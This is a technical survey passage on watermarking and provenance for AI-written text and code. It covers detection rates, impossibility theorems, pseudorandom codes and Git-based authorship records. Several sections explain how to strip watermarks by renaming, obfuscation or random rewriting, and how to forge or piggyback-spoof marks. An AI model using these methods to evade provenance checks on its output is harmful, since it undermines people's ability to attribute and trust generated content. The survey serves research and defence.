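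TextSeal's bound on false accusations applies only to the finding that a document contains marked text. Once that test succeeds, the software uses a moving average to locate the exact boundaries of the marked passages. It doesn't correct for multiple tests at this step, so the document's p-value doesn't apply to each highlighted sentence.

Such a report could also estimate how heavily someone has edited a span. TextSeal2 can combine keys that use contexts of different lengths. Since edits damage longer contexts more, a checker could compare the signal left under each key to estimate the share of tokens replaced.

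Even an unedited span doesn't show whether the model wrote the passage or polished a person's draft. Zhou and colleagues mention that a provider could use separate keys for the two tasks. The provider's software would then have to identify the task, and if a user pasted in another model's text for polishing, it would apply the key meant for human drafts.

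## Does attribution survive when AI-written code is refactored?

Programmers rewrite code far more often than most people rewrite prose. They rename variables to match a project's conventions, run formatters that change the layout of whole files, and reorganise functions so others can maintain them. None of this changes what the program does, and software can do much of it automatically.

A watermark in code also starts out weaker, because syntax and correctness leave the model fewer choices and code samples are often short. *Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong et al., 2023) reports that human solutions in three standard sets of Python problems averaged only 57 tokens.

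### One function, three edits

Suppose the coding agent from the first section writes its function for adding up orders in Python:

```python
def order_totals(orders):
    totals = {}
    for order in orders:
        name = order["customer"]
        totals[name] = totals.get(name, 0) + order["amount"]
    return totals
```

The function has 46 tokens if each name, symbol and line break (with its indentation) counts as one. Real models split some of these into smaller pieces. As in prose, a position keeps its signal only if its token and the whole context before it stay the same.

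A formatter might first change the indentation from four spaces to two. The programmer might instead rename the four variables, which changes 12 tokens scattered over the function. Or she might rename them and also restructure the code as in the first section, using the data-analysis library pandas:

```python
import pandas as pd

def by_customer(rows):
    return pd.DataFrame(rows).groupby("customer")

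def order_totals(rows):
    return by_customer(rows)["amount"].sum().to_dict()
```

| Edit to the original | Pairs intact (one-token context) | Five-token windows intact (four-token context) |
|---|---|---|
| New indentation | 35 of 45 | 19 of 42 |
| Four variables renamed | 22 of 45 | 2 of 42 |
| Renamed and restructured | 7 of 45 | 0 of 42 |

Even the surviving windows provide little evidence. The two left after renaming end in "for" and "return", where almost no other token was likely. The seven pairs left after restructuring come from the function's name, the "amount" field and Python's grammar.

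Both versions return the same totals for any non-empty list of orders. You can't tell from that behaviour who wrote the function, because someone who had never seen the agent's version could write another that does the same thing. In *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, Choi, Gao and Duan (2026) prove a version of this for marks that don't change a program's behaviour. Someone who rewrites a marked program using only its behaviour as a guide has the same information as if it had no mark, so the new code can't depend on the mark. With their 24-bit identifiers, a detector would find the right one by luck about once in 17 million tries.

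### Marks in the tokens

An ordinary green-list watermark can break code if it is strong and be undetectable if it is weak. Lee and colleagues tried to avoid both problems with SWEET, which applies the green list only where the model's entropy is above a threshold. The detector counts only tokens at those positions.

The SWEET experiments used the code model StarCoder on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with automatic tests. Without a watermark, 33.4% of the model's programs passed the tests. A green-list watermark strong enough to reach a detection AUC of 0.90 cut this to 25.3%, while SWEET reached an AUC of 0.94 with 32.6% of programs passing. SWEET lowered the pass rate more on a set of data-science problems, from 26.3% to 18.8% at an AUC of 0.92.

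Many high-entropy tokens in code are variable names, and SWEET's AUC fell to about 0.8 when Lee and colleagues renamed every variable in 273 watermarked programs. SWEET's detector, like TextSeal's entropy weighting, needs a language model, and it works best with the original prompt, which a checker rarely has.

In *Is The Watermarking Of LLM-Generated Code Robust?*, Suresh, Ugare and colleagues (2024) tested other common changes on programs that Llama-7B wrote for HumanEval. Single functions of about 100 tokens were too short for reliable watermark detection, so the researchers tested three functions at a time. They applied each kind of change five times.

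| Change | Green list detected | Unigram detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 76% |
| Variables renamed | 57% | 20% |
| Print statements added | 58% | 32% |
| Unused code added | 38% | 1% |
| Statements wrapped in error handling | 22% | 11% |

False positive rates ranged from 0% to 6%. Unigram did worse, even though its single fixed green list should make it more robust. This may be because programs repeat the same few tokens, so one new name or inserted phrase can shift the green count many times in the same direction.

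More extensive changes can erase these marks completely. *Disappearing Ink* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies watermarks that depend on the preceding few tokens, including green lists and SynthID-Text. It models code obfuscation, which makes a program harder to read without changing what it does, as a series of random, reversible changes. After enough changes, the result depends only on which versions of the program the changes can reach, and no longer on which version came first.

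Their theorem also assumes that the detector flags programs in each such group as often as it flags ordinary unmarked code. If so, the detector flags obfuscated marked code only at its false positive rate. The result depends heavily on this assumption, which held in 96% of the 1,620 groups they tested. In experiments with Python and JavaScript, obfuscation brought AUCs close to 0.5. Because the theorem needs many changes to erase the original's influence, it doesn't rule out detection after a few renames.

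Better models may make the problem worse. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite existing text while adding a watermark. When Llama-3.1-8B rewrote English Wikipedia passages of 400 to 600 tokens, the watermark was typically strong enough that unmarked text would score as high only about once in 6,500 tries. For working code, unmarked samples would score as high about once in five tries. The code samples were much shorter, averaging 80 tokens in one set and 180 in the other, which explains part of the gap.

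After this rewriting, 92% of the 8-billion-parameter model's functions still passed their tests, but the detector caught only 3% of those at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Making the model's choices more random raised detection to 29% and lowered the pass rate to 71%. At least 90% of the 70-billion-parameter model's functions still worked at every setting, but the detector caught almost none of them because the larger model's output had less entropy.

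In one example from the study, the marked function differs from the original in little more than three variable names. A programmer who renamed those variables again would remove most of the evidence.

### Marks in names and structure

Several newer watermarks don't depend on the exact tokens. Choi and colleagues' scheme stores two bits in the style of each variable name in finished code, such as `order_total` or `orderTotal`, and another bit in each choice between equivalent forms, such as `x = x + 1` and `x += 1`. These bits encode a 24-bit identifier for the model. Each bit of the identifier is decided by a vote across several places in the file, and an error-correcting code repairs mistakes. The `order_totals` function is far too short to hold the identifier, since even the smallest files in their tests averaged about 41 lines.

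The results below are for their strongest error correction.

| Edit | Identifier recovered |
|---|---|
| Reformatting | 100% |
| Eight variables renamed | 97.6% |
| Order of operands changed throughout, as in `a + b` to `b + a` | 29.9% |
| Refactoring by GPT-3.5-turbo | 32.8% |
| Refactoring by GPT-4.1 | 0% |

The last two rows came from an ordinary request to refactor the code without changing its behaviour. GPT-3.5-turbo often kept some names, while GPT-4.1 replaced them all.

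An automatic style check could also do more damage than the eight renames suggest. In a typical file from the tests, variable names supply 42 of the 64 votes. If a project requires all names to follow one style, those 42 votes no longer carry information, and the mark depends on the other 22.

*SynMark* (Xu, Liu and Yin, 2026) instead marks code while the model writes it. A small network estimates what the code written so far does, and this estimate determines which part of an 8-bit message the next token should carry. Renaming a variable hardly changes the estimate. Renaming every identifier reduced the share of bits the detector recovered from 87–89% to 82–84%. On another model, changing loops, conditions and other structures reduced recovery from 80% to 64%. Guessing would recover 50%.

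These percentages are for single bits. If errors are independent, all eight bits are correct in less than a quarter of renamed programs and about 3% of restructured ones. Xu and colleagues don't claim the mark survives when another model regenerates the whole program.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) designed the watermark in *RoCoMark* to survive refactoring. They trained it on code that language models had rewritten, so that it would favour names and structures that rewriters tend to keep. They then had five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rewrite marked Python programs, and counted only rewrites that still worked. The detector's average AUC was 0.74. For one of the five models, it caught 46% of the rewrites, with a false positive rate of 4.6%. At those rates, if one program in ten carried the mark, only about 53% of the programs it flagged would be marked.

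This result doesn't contradict the theorem by Choi and colleagues, because a language model has access to the source code as well as its behaviour and may copy parts of it. The task was also easier than in their GPT-4.1 test, since the detector had to recover four bits instead of 24.

Compilation, which turns source code into machine instructions, usually discards comments, layout and local variable names. *DuCodeMark* (2026) reports that two earlier watermarks for code used as training data disappeared when C programs were compiled and then converted back into source code. Some older software watermarks avoid this loss by adding the mark during compilation. *MCGMark* (2024) rejects such methods for AI-written code, arguing that models don't run the code they write. Coding agents now run their code, but a mark added during compilation would still be missing from the source code they hand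 over.

Another option is to store the original programs, as *CLASP* (2025) does. It recovers a mark by finding the most likely original and comparing it with the code being checked. The comparison makes it easier to see which changes carry the mark, but the method depends on a stored record, as retrieval systems for prose do.

### Recording authorship as the code is written

Software projects already keep detailed records of changes, usually in a program called Git. Each saved set of changes, or commit, has an author, a date, a message and a link to the commit before it. A coding agent can credit itself in the message with a line called a trailer, such as "Co-authored-by: Claude". *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) identified 48,563 agent commits in 1,219 projects by searching for trailers and author names.

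The absence of a commit trailer naming an AI agent is weak evidence that a person wrote the code. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a mathematical project in which language models wrote all the formal code, but only 788 of the 2,778 commits (28.4%) named an agent. Early on, the agents ran on developers' computers and used the developers' Git accounts.

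A signed commit is harder to fake because the digital signature shows whose key was used to sign it. But the key's owner may not have written the code. If an agent commits through a developer's account with the developer's key, the signature is the developer's.

Coding agents can also be identified by their habits. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) used features such as message style and the structure of changes to tell five agents apart in 33,580 pull requests, which are proposals to add changes to a project. The classifier scored 97.2% on a measure that counts both missed and wrong identifications against it. Much of this evidence is in the pull request, so it is lost when someone copies only the code.

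Trailers describe whole commits, but a checker may want to know about one function. Git's "blame" command shows which commit last changed each line. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), a consultancy's assessment of the format, points out that the command doesn't show whether a person or an AI made the change.

*Agent Trace* (2026), an open draft format from the coding-tool maker Cursor, adds that information. An agent records which lines it wrote in which file and version, and can include the model's name and a link to the conversation. Each range of lines can be labelled human, AI, mixed or unknown. To look up a line, a checker uses blame to find the commit that last changed it, then finds the trace for that commit.

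This lookup can be misleading after refactoring. If the programmer commits her new version of `order_totals`, blame assigns nearly every line to her. The agent's version is still in the history, but the checker has to look further back. *Between the Commits* (2026) does this for a codebase written entirely by AI, using a Git command that follows a block of lines through earlier commits. Such a history can show what the agent wrote, what the programmer changed and when, even if no watermark remains.

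### When code moves

The history is useful only while the code stays connected to it. The table shows what happens to each kind of record when someone reorganises or reuses the code.

| Record | Squash | File move | Copy into another project | Rewrite in another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trailer | Kept if the new message repeats it | Kept in the history | Lost if only the code is copied | New commit needs its own |
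| Commit signature | Doesn't cover the new commit | Old commit stays signed | Lost if only the code is copied | Doesn't cover the new code |
| Agent Trace record | Needs a link to the new commit | Works if the tool follows the move | Can match exact lines if the record includes a hash | No automatic link |

Squashing combines several commits into one, often before a programmer adds her work to the main version of a project. If she squashes the agent's commit with her refactoring, the main history shows only the finished function. A trailer can still record that the agent contributed, but not that it wrote a loop she later replaced.

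The open-source tool agentdiff is meant to preserve more detail. It writes signed, line-level records for several coding agents and gives each record an ID that doesn't depend on the commit, so the record can survive a squash. However, its line numbers still refer to the old version, so a tool has to work out where those lines are now. Cursor's format leaves storage, merges and other history changes to the developers who implement it.

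Git can usually follow a whole file when someone moves it, but if they move just one function into another file, an ordinary blame search may stop at the commit that moved it. Agent Trace therefore allows a record to include a hash of the lines, which still matches if the lines appear unchanged elsewhere.

A programmer who pastes `order_totals` into another project does not copy its Git history. Someone with access to the original records could recognise an exact copy by its hash, but nothing in the new project points to those records. A watermark would remain in the pasted code, but 46 tokens are too few to detect one reliably. A signed C2PA block in the source file could be carried over, but only if the programmer copies it too.

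If a developer rewrites the agent's function in Java, the hash no longer matches and almost none of the original token windows remain. Tracing the Java version back to the agent's then depends on someone having recorded the source file and commit when the code was translated. Agent Trace doesn't require this, although its records can link to related resources.

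## What do the impossibility theorems rule out, and what can be proved?

The detection rates in the earlier sections are for particular watermarks, and a better design might raise them. A few theorems show that no watermark, whatever its design, can withstand certain changes, while others prove that a particular kind of watermark always withstands certain others. These results are consistent because the theorems concern different changes.

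### When human and machine text look alike

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on every detector that separates two kinds of text. The limit depends on the total variation distance, TV, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same set of texts. If 60% of a model's paragraphs about honeybees mention the waggle dance and 40% of people's paragraphs do, TV is at least 0.2. It is 0 if the sources write identically and 1 if they never produce the same text. For any detector,

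AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

A detector flags some set of texts, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The best possible curve starts at a height of TV, rises by the same amount as the false positive rate, and levels off at 1. The formula gives the area under this curve.

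With a TV of 0.2, the AUC is at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector catches at most 21% of the machine texts. Catching 90% of them at that rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

Sadasivan and colleagues expect the distance between AI and human text to shrink as models get better at imitating people. They estimated it for four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and found that larger versions were closer to human text. To make the estimate feasible, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only sequences of groups.

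Chatbots may not follow this trend, because their makers train them further to answer in a particular style. The commercial detector Pangram reached an AUC of 0.998, which the bound allows only if TV is about 0.94 or more. Pangram had more trouble detecting text from models that imitated particular scientists, so TV can be reduced deliberately.

A detector can also look at more text. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues showed in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that if two sources differ at all, the distance between collections of n independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. In the waggle-dance example, a detector that checks one paragraph for the phrase has an AUC of 0.60. With 25 paragraphs from the same source, the AUC is about 0.93, and with 100 it is 0.998. If the gap were 55% to 45%, the detector would need about 400 paragraphs to reach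 0.998.

This reply helps a website that suspects an account with hundreds of posts much more than it helps a teacher with one essay. An essay's sentences provide several samples, but they aren't independent. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* notes that the reply also has a version for dependent samples.

Neither result is much of an obstacle to a watermark, because a watermark deliberately increases the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text. For example, if a strict green list covers half the vocabulary, only one in 4,096 human texts of twelve tokens is all green. For a checker with the key, TV is then at least 4,095/4,096, so the bound allows an almost perfect detector.

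Paraphrasing shrinks the distance again, and Sadasivan and colleagues use the same bound to explain why it can hide a watermark.

### The theorem against strong watermarks

How much rewriting can any watermark take? Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without making the text clearly worse. A weak watermark only has to resist a specified set of changes, such as a limited number of edits. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if two assumptions hold:

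- The person changing the text can check whether a new version answers the prompt at least as well as the original.
- The person can make random changes that keep the quality reasonably often, and a series of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other.

Quality is judged against the prompt here, so the new version doesn't have to mean the same as the old one. For example, a student who has to explain why honeybees swarm could replace the chatbot's essay with any essay that would get the same grade, even if it isn't a paraphrase.

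To see how the proof works, suppose a paragraph has eight places where either of two words fits equally well, which gives 256 good versions. The key marks one word at each place as green. The model writes the all-green version, and the detector flags any version with at least seven green words. Nine of the 256 versions qualify, so the false positive rate is 3.5%.

Suppose someone repeatedly picks a place at random and tosses a coin to choose its word. After about 22 steps on average, every place has had at least one toss, and all 256 versions are equally likely. Because the tosses don't depend on the key, the detector flags the result 3.5% of the time, the same rate as for any unmarked text.

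The general proof treats all good answers as points in a network and the changes as a random walk between them. The person discards any change that lowers the quality and tries again. After a long enough walk, the probability of being at any given answer no longer depends on the starting answer or the key. The chance that the detector flags the final answer therefore falls to roughly the false positive rate, which any useful detector has to keep low. The person doesn't need the key or any knowledge of the watermarking method. The theorem holds even if the detector has the original prompt.

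The main theorem gives the attack a success rate of about (1 − false positive rate)/2, or 45% against a detector with a false positive rate of 10%. The rate is halved because the theorem, for simplicity, assumes connections only among answers of at least median quality, and about half of the model's answers start below that. An extended version also assumes connections among weaker answers, and its success rate can get arbitrarily close to the maximum, which is 90% for this detector.

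In experiments with three text watermarks, this kind of random rewriting lowered the average scores below a common detection threshold, with only a minor loss of quality.

Feng and colleagues describe the theorem as a "proven ceiling" on robustness. It is a ceiling only where both assumptions hold.

### Where the assumptions hold

Zhang and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that checking a text is usually no harder than writing it. The watermarked model could even grade the new versions itself. This seems right for general essays and becomes more plausible as models improve.

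Some texts take as much work to check as to write. Examples are a summary of a 300-page contract, a long calculation, or an article about letters found in an archive. Someone who doesn't know when a letter was written can't tell that a change from 1951 to 1957 has made the article worse, so the walk leaves the set of good answers unnoticed. For example, the removal model that Liu and colleagues tested often dropped substantial points. A person who only wants the text to look good can ignore this, but the theorem no longer guarantees equal quality.

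The second assumption fails if a prompt has only one good answer. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a set of equations with a single solution and a prescribed format. A watermark is also impossible in that case. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% can count at most about 1% of the good answers as marked, so a watermark requires at least a hundred good answers if they are equally likely. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the assumption should hold wherever a watermark is feasible.

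This argument skips a step. A watermark requires many good answers, but the theorem also requires paths between them. In a program, renaming a variable in one line breaks the code until every other line that uses it changes too. In a sonnet, a new rhyme word may require a new partner two lines later. Zhang and colleagues can reply that a change need not be small and has to succeed only some of the time. But larger changes tend to fail more often, and the number of attempts in the theorem is proportional to the length of the walk divided by the success rate.

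If there are paths between all the answers, the walk eventually loses its connection to the starting text, but how long this takes depends on how the answers are connected. In the example with eight independent places, 22 steps are enough. If the good answers form two large groups with a single narrow path between them, the walk could stay in one group for a very long time. The theorem is therefore most worrying for ordinary prose, because it offers many small and fairly independent choices, which also make it easy to watermark.

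The theorem in *Disappearing Ink* rests on a similar argument for code, but it needs no quality check because the random changes never alter a program's behaviour.

A thought experiment suggests that strong watermarking will become even harder as models become more capable. Suppose a prompt includes an arbitrary extra condition that only one of the good answers satisfies. A model that can meet the condition has only one good answer to give, so it can't embed a watermark by choosing among answers. Zhang and colleagues present this only as an intuition, since the models of 2023 couldn't meet such conditions.

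After such a walk, a "no match" result may even be fair, since the final essay may share none of the chatbot's sentences or arguments.

### Codes that look random

The positive results apply to an editor who can make only certain changes. They use error-correcting codes, which add redundancy. The simplest code repeats each bit three times, so 010 becomes 000111000. If an error turns this into 010111000, taking the majority in each group of three still gives 010.

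A provider could let the bits of a code guide the model's word choices, but a repetition code would be easy to spot, because only one random nine-bit string in 64 consists of three uniform groups of three. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) therefore introduced codes that look random to anyone without the key. The resulting watermark is undetectable, meaning that no efficient program without the key can tell the marked model from the unmarked one, however many responses it collects. The watermark therefore can't noticeably lower the quality of the text by any measure that a computer can calculate efficiently.

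The redundancy is in secret parity checks. Each check is a small set of positions, such as 2, 5 and 7, whose bits should add up to an even number. A random string passes about half of the checks, while a string from the code passes many more. If errors flip a random share p of the bits, a check on t positions still passes with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2p)^t / 2

If 20% of the bits in a marked text are flipped and each check covers three positions, a check passes 60.8% of the time. On average, 608 of 1,000 checks would then pass, compared with 500 for unmarked text, a difference of 6.8 standard deviations.

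However, checks on three positions are easy to find. A string of 1,000 bits has only 166 million sets of three positions, so a computer can try them all on a collection of marked texts. It has 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten, but after the same errors, a check on ten positions passes only 50.3% of the time, and the detector needs about 440,000 checks for a z of 4. A code can't hold more independent checks than it has bits, so the text would have to be very long. Watermarks with short and long contexts have the same trade-off between surviving edits and hiding the pattern. Christ and Gunn let the number of positions per check grow with the logarithm of the code's length.

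Their simplest method for placing the code in a text treats each token as one bit. Suppose the model would write a 1 with a probability of 30%. If the code has a 0 at that position, the software writes a 0. If the code has a 1, it writes a 1 with a probability of 60%. The code's bits look like fair coin tosses, so the text still has a 1 there 30% of the time, and its bit matches the code's 80% of the time. If the model's probability of a 1 is only 1%, the match rate falls to 51%. Low entropy therefore acts like errors in the text before anyone edits it.

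Christ and Gunn prove that if a text is long enough and has enough entropy, a detector finds the watermark even after random substitutions flip a fixed fraction of the bits, for any fraction below half. A randomly chosen replacement word has the same bit as the original half the time, so replacing 20% of the words flips only about 10% of the bits.

Deletions are harder to handle because each one shifts every later bit. Christ and Gunn replace each bit of the code with a random group of bits whose majority matches it. A 1 might become 110 or 101, though the real groups are much longer. The decoder cuts the edited text into groups of equal length and takes the majority in each. Random deletions are spread fairly evenly, so most groups still roughly line up with the originals.

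This works for any fixed rate of random deletions below 100%, but only if the text rarely repeats words. The amount of text needed for the watermark also grows faster than the square of the original code's length.

The guarantee that the pattern stays hidden depends on the learning parity with noise assumption, which is roughly that no efficient program can distinguish slightly corrupted solutions of random linear equations from random bits. Christ and Gunn give two versions of the proof. One uses a stronger form of this assumption, and the other adds a second assumption, that a hidden parity check is hard to detect. Christ and Gunn changed the settings used in their first draft after a reviewer pointed out that a published result had refuted the second assumption for those settings.

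### Edits in the worst places

But people don't edit at random. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) proves a guarantee that holds even if an opponent chooses where to edit. It measures edits by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another.

The method avoids shifting positions by ignoring the order of the symbols. Suppose the code is 01101000, which has a 1 at positions 2, 3 and 5. The encoder writes the symbols 2, 3 and 5 in any order, say 5 2 3. If someone deletes the 3, one bit changes from 1 to 0. If someone inserts a 7, one bit changes from 0 to 1. Replacing the 2 with an 8 changes two bits. The other bits stay the same after each edit, so the decoder can correct the wrong ones as before. In a text, a secret function assigns each token in the vocabulary to one of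 these symbols.

The theorem covers edits to a share of the tokens proportional to the square of the entropy rate (the text's entropy divided by the maximum possible for its length). The share depends on the square for two reasons. Where the model has little choice of token, it can't follow the code, and the resulting errors use up most of the code's capacity for correction. The editor can also concentrate edits on the highest-entropy passages, where they do the most damage.

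The theorem allows a constant share of edits, but its conditions imply that this share must be below h²/864, where h is the entropy rate. For text with the maximum entropy, that is fewer than one edit in 864 tokens. With an entropy rate of 0.2, it is fewer than one in 21,600. Even a rate of 0.2 leaves a lot of choice, equivalent to about nine equally likely next tokens at every step for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Golowich and Moitra's example of an easy edit, replacing 5% of the words with synonyms, is at least 43 times the limit.

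The proof also requires a vocabulary of more than 10⁴⁴ tokens, even for text with maximum entropy and codes of only 100 symbols. Real models have tens or hundreds of thousands. Golowich and Moitra suggest treating several consecutive tokens as one symbol, but if the groups have a fixed size, an inserted token shifts the boundaries of every later group.

The result is best read as a proof that such a watermark can exist. Golowich and Moitra say that a more efficient construction would be desirable. They make the cryptographic assumption that certain functions look random on random inputs even though each reads only a few bits of the input. They consider this assumption weaker, and therefore safer, than the ones behind Christ and Gunn's codes.

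### Guarantees for blocks

Counting edits over a whole document works poorly for text that people quote or merge. If an editor rewrites six of an essay's ten passages and barely touches the other four, the edit count is large, but four passages still carry the watermark. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, instead divide the model's output into blocks and require detection whenever the edited text stays close to enough of them. If three blocks are enough, the guarantee covers this essay because four passages are nearly unchanged.

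Their proofs also cover people who send many prompts, choose each one after seeing the earlier answers, and combine the results. They call this adaptive prompting and describe their guarantees as the first for users who make more than one query. An earlier version of the paper wrongly claimed that, for certain watermarks, robustness for a single prompt automatically extends to many.

The framework also turns a watermark that can only be detected as present or absent into one that carries a message, such as a user's identifier. It can trace a text to a user even when several users work together. The edits it tolerates within a block depend on the existing watermark it builds on.

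| Guarantee | Edits tolerated | Entropy needed | Cryptographic assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christ and Gunn | Random substitutions that flip any fixed share of bits below 50%, and random deletions at any fixed rate below 100% | Enough in the remaining text; for deletions, also few repeated words | Learning parity with noise is hard; one version also assumes that hidden parity checks are hard to detect |
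| Golowich and Moitra | Substitutions, insertions and deletions anywhere, up to a small multiple of the squared entropy rate | A constant share of the maximum | Functions that read few bits can look random |
| Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach | Any edits that leave the text close to enough blocks | Set by the underlying watermark | Set by the underlying watermark |

*High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) concerns codes that handle insertions and deletions and fit more of a message into a given length.

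Practical watermarks use some of the same ideas but lack the full guarantees. In CORE-BREW, Kim and colleagues give each block of text its own code. Their detector tries shifting each block a few positions in either direction, in case someone has inserted or deleted words. It treats low-entropy positions as missing instead of wrong, so they add no false evidence. The watermark visibly changes the model's writing, since the marked text is less predictable to another language model.

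### Why both kinds of theorem can be true

The watermark in the paragraph with eight interchangeable words is consistent with both kinds of theorem. If an editor may change only one word, at least seven green words remain and the detector always flags the text, but it flags the text only 3.5% of the time if the editor may change as many words as they like.

Zhang and colleagues accept that a watermark may resist someone who can make only a limited number of changes, but don't study that case. Golowich and Moitra don't expect to stop a determined opponent, who could train an unmarked model. They have in mind "honest" editors who want to improve a text and "lazy" ones with little time or money, such as a student with an essay due the next morning.

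Edit distance gives a rough idea of where common changes fall. The table applies it to the eight-word sentence "The old queen leaves with half the colony".

| Change | New sentence | Edit distance in words |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym swap | The old queen departs with half the colony | 1 |
| Paraphrase | Half the bees depart with the former queen | 7 |
| Translation | La vieja reina se va con la mitad de la colonia | 11 |

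The guarantees are meant for changes like scattered synonym swaps in a long document, but when the editor chooses the edits, the limits proved so far are far stricter than one word in eight. A paraphrase changes almost every word and also reorders them, which random substitutions and deletions don't. The translation takes more edits than the original has words, so by edit count it is no closer to the English sentence than an unrelated one would be. Only a block guarantee could still help, and only if the editor left other passages nearly unchanged.

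A watermark can survive an edit that no guarantee covers. A single paraphrase is much less thorough than the long random walk in the impossibility theorem, and detectors in the earlier tests still caught roughly half of paraphrased texts. Neither kind of theorem predicts the detection rate for such edits, so researchers have to measure it. A proof that covered paraphrase and translation would have to measure closeness by meaning, which would require an exact definition of when two texts mean the same thing.

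## Can a mark that survives editing vouch for words the model never wrote?

A robust watermark survives small edits, including edits that make the text false. Suppose the honeybee paragraph contains the sentence "A swarm is dangerous to people with a severe allergy", and someone inserts "not" after "is". The original paragraph had 200 tokens, 150 of them green, which gives a z-score of 7.07. The insertion adds one unmarked token and removes the watermark signal from the next one, so the z-score falls to 7.02 on average, or to 6.91 if the watermark uses a four-token context.

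Both scores are far above the threshold of 4, so the detector still attributes the paragraph to the model, including medical advice that the model never gave. A stricter threshold wouldn't expose the edit, because the scores of unedited paragraphs of this length vary by almost a point either way.

### How many words can change

*No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of false attribution piggyback spoofing. The researchers compared texts carrying a green-list watermark with versions in which a few changed words made the content wrong. Of the altered texts, 94% still had a z-score above 4. The researchers read 100 of them and found that 92 were fluent and either inaccurate or opposite in meaning to the original. One altered text described Alan Turing as an American born in 1950, and its z-score stayed at 5.98. In another test, on three kinds of watermark,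 they could add offensive words amounting to more than 20% of the median text's length before the detector missed it.

Pang and colleagues also give the most that replacing one token can change a green-list score:

(h + 1) / √(γ(1−γ)T)

where h is the number of preceding tokens in the context. For the honeybee paragraph, this is 0.28 with a one-token context and 0.71 with a four-token context. Even if every replacement did the maximum damage, the paragraph would stay above the threshold after ten replacements in the first case and four in the second. The same number measures how much honest editing the mark can survive and how many words someone can falsify under it. Pang and colleagues conclude that a robust watermark alone is not suitable as proof that content is authentic.

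### Design choices that change the risk

Anyone can alter a marked text without knowing the key. Marking a text the model never wrote is harder, because the forger has to learn the pattern from many outputs or get feedback from a detector. Unforgeability protects against this second kind of false attribution.

Pang and colleagues tested several design choices that affect forgery. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) tested others in the Meta paper *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*

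| Design choice | Effect on forgery | Drawback or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Three-token context instead of two | Learned forgeries succeed on at most 3% of texts instead of most | The mark survives less editing |
| Three keys instead of one | Success falls from 91% to 13% | Using many keys makes the mark easier to remove |
| Public detector that returns a score | 98% success against green lists | – |
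| The same detector with noise added to its score | Success falls to 0% | Accuracy falls from 98.2% to 97.2% |
| Public detector that answers only yes or no | About 1% success at most | The answer can help someone remove the mark |

The rows come from different watermarks and attackers, so they show the direction of each effect better than its size. For example, Pang and colleagues note that other researchers had forged marks even with a four-token context. Of these choices, only a longer context makes it harder to alter a marked text unnoticed, and it helps only a little, as the inserted "not" shows.

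Milis and colleagues propose a compromise for public detection. The provider marks text with two keys, publishes a detector for one and keeps the other secret. Someone who uses the public detector to forge a mark raises only the public score, and the provider can notice the imbalance. But when forgers could see the public score of every token and were careful not to raise it too far, up to 45% of their texts passed both of the provider's checks. Comparing the scores also can't reveal the inserted "not", because that edit weakens both signals by about the same amount.

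### Signatures that anyone can check

A provider accused of producing a harmful text is a poor judge of whether its own watermark is there. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023) give this as one reason for *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*. Their method hides a digital signature in the wording:

1. The model writes a short opening passage of 16 or 32 characters as usual.
2. The software signs a hash of that passage with the provider's secret key and adds some error correction, which gives about 330 to 360 bits.
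3. The model writes the following text in short pieces. It retries each piece until the piece's hash matches the next one or two bits of the signature.

Anyone with the public key can recover the bits and verify the signature, but only the provider can create a new signature. The error correction is meant for passages where the model has little choice of words, not for later edits. Each hash depends on the earlier pieces, so an inserted "not" scrambles the bits after it and the signature fails verification.

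An honest correction has the same effect. One signature takes up about 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, so the honeybee paragraph is too short to hold one. If an editor changes one token in 500 at random, a given run of 1,000 tokens survives intact only 14% of the time. A valid signature also covers only the passage that contains it. In a long report with several signatures, someone could reverse the meaning of a sentence in one passage and another passage would still verify.

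*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) proves that a publicly detectable image watermark can, in theory, survive ordinary changes. However, it needs a compact description of a picture that nobody can match with a different picture, and current image models don't provide such a description. For text, Milis and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that no cryptographic method was yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once.

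Lin and colleagues relax the definition of forgery to allow for marks that survive editing. They count a text as a forgery only if it verifies and is far from everything the model wrote, whereas a strict definition counts any changed text that still verifies. In their scheme, each block of text carries a signed hash of the block before it. Unlike an ordinary hash, this one shows whether two blocks are close and, for substitutions, exactly where they differ.

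If someone changed "very dangerous" to "not dangerous" in a paragraph, the result would still be close to the original, so the detector should accept it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a text can be close by their measure and still not deserve attribution. To address this, their recovery feature returns the original wording so that a person can see the "very" and decide. The proof does not cover inserted or deleted words. The scheme also does not protect the last block against forgery, because no later block carries its signature.

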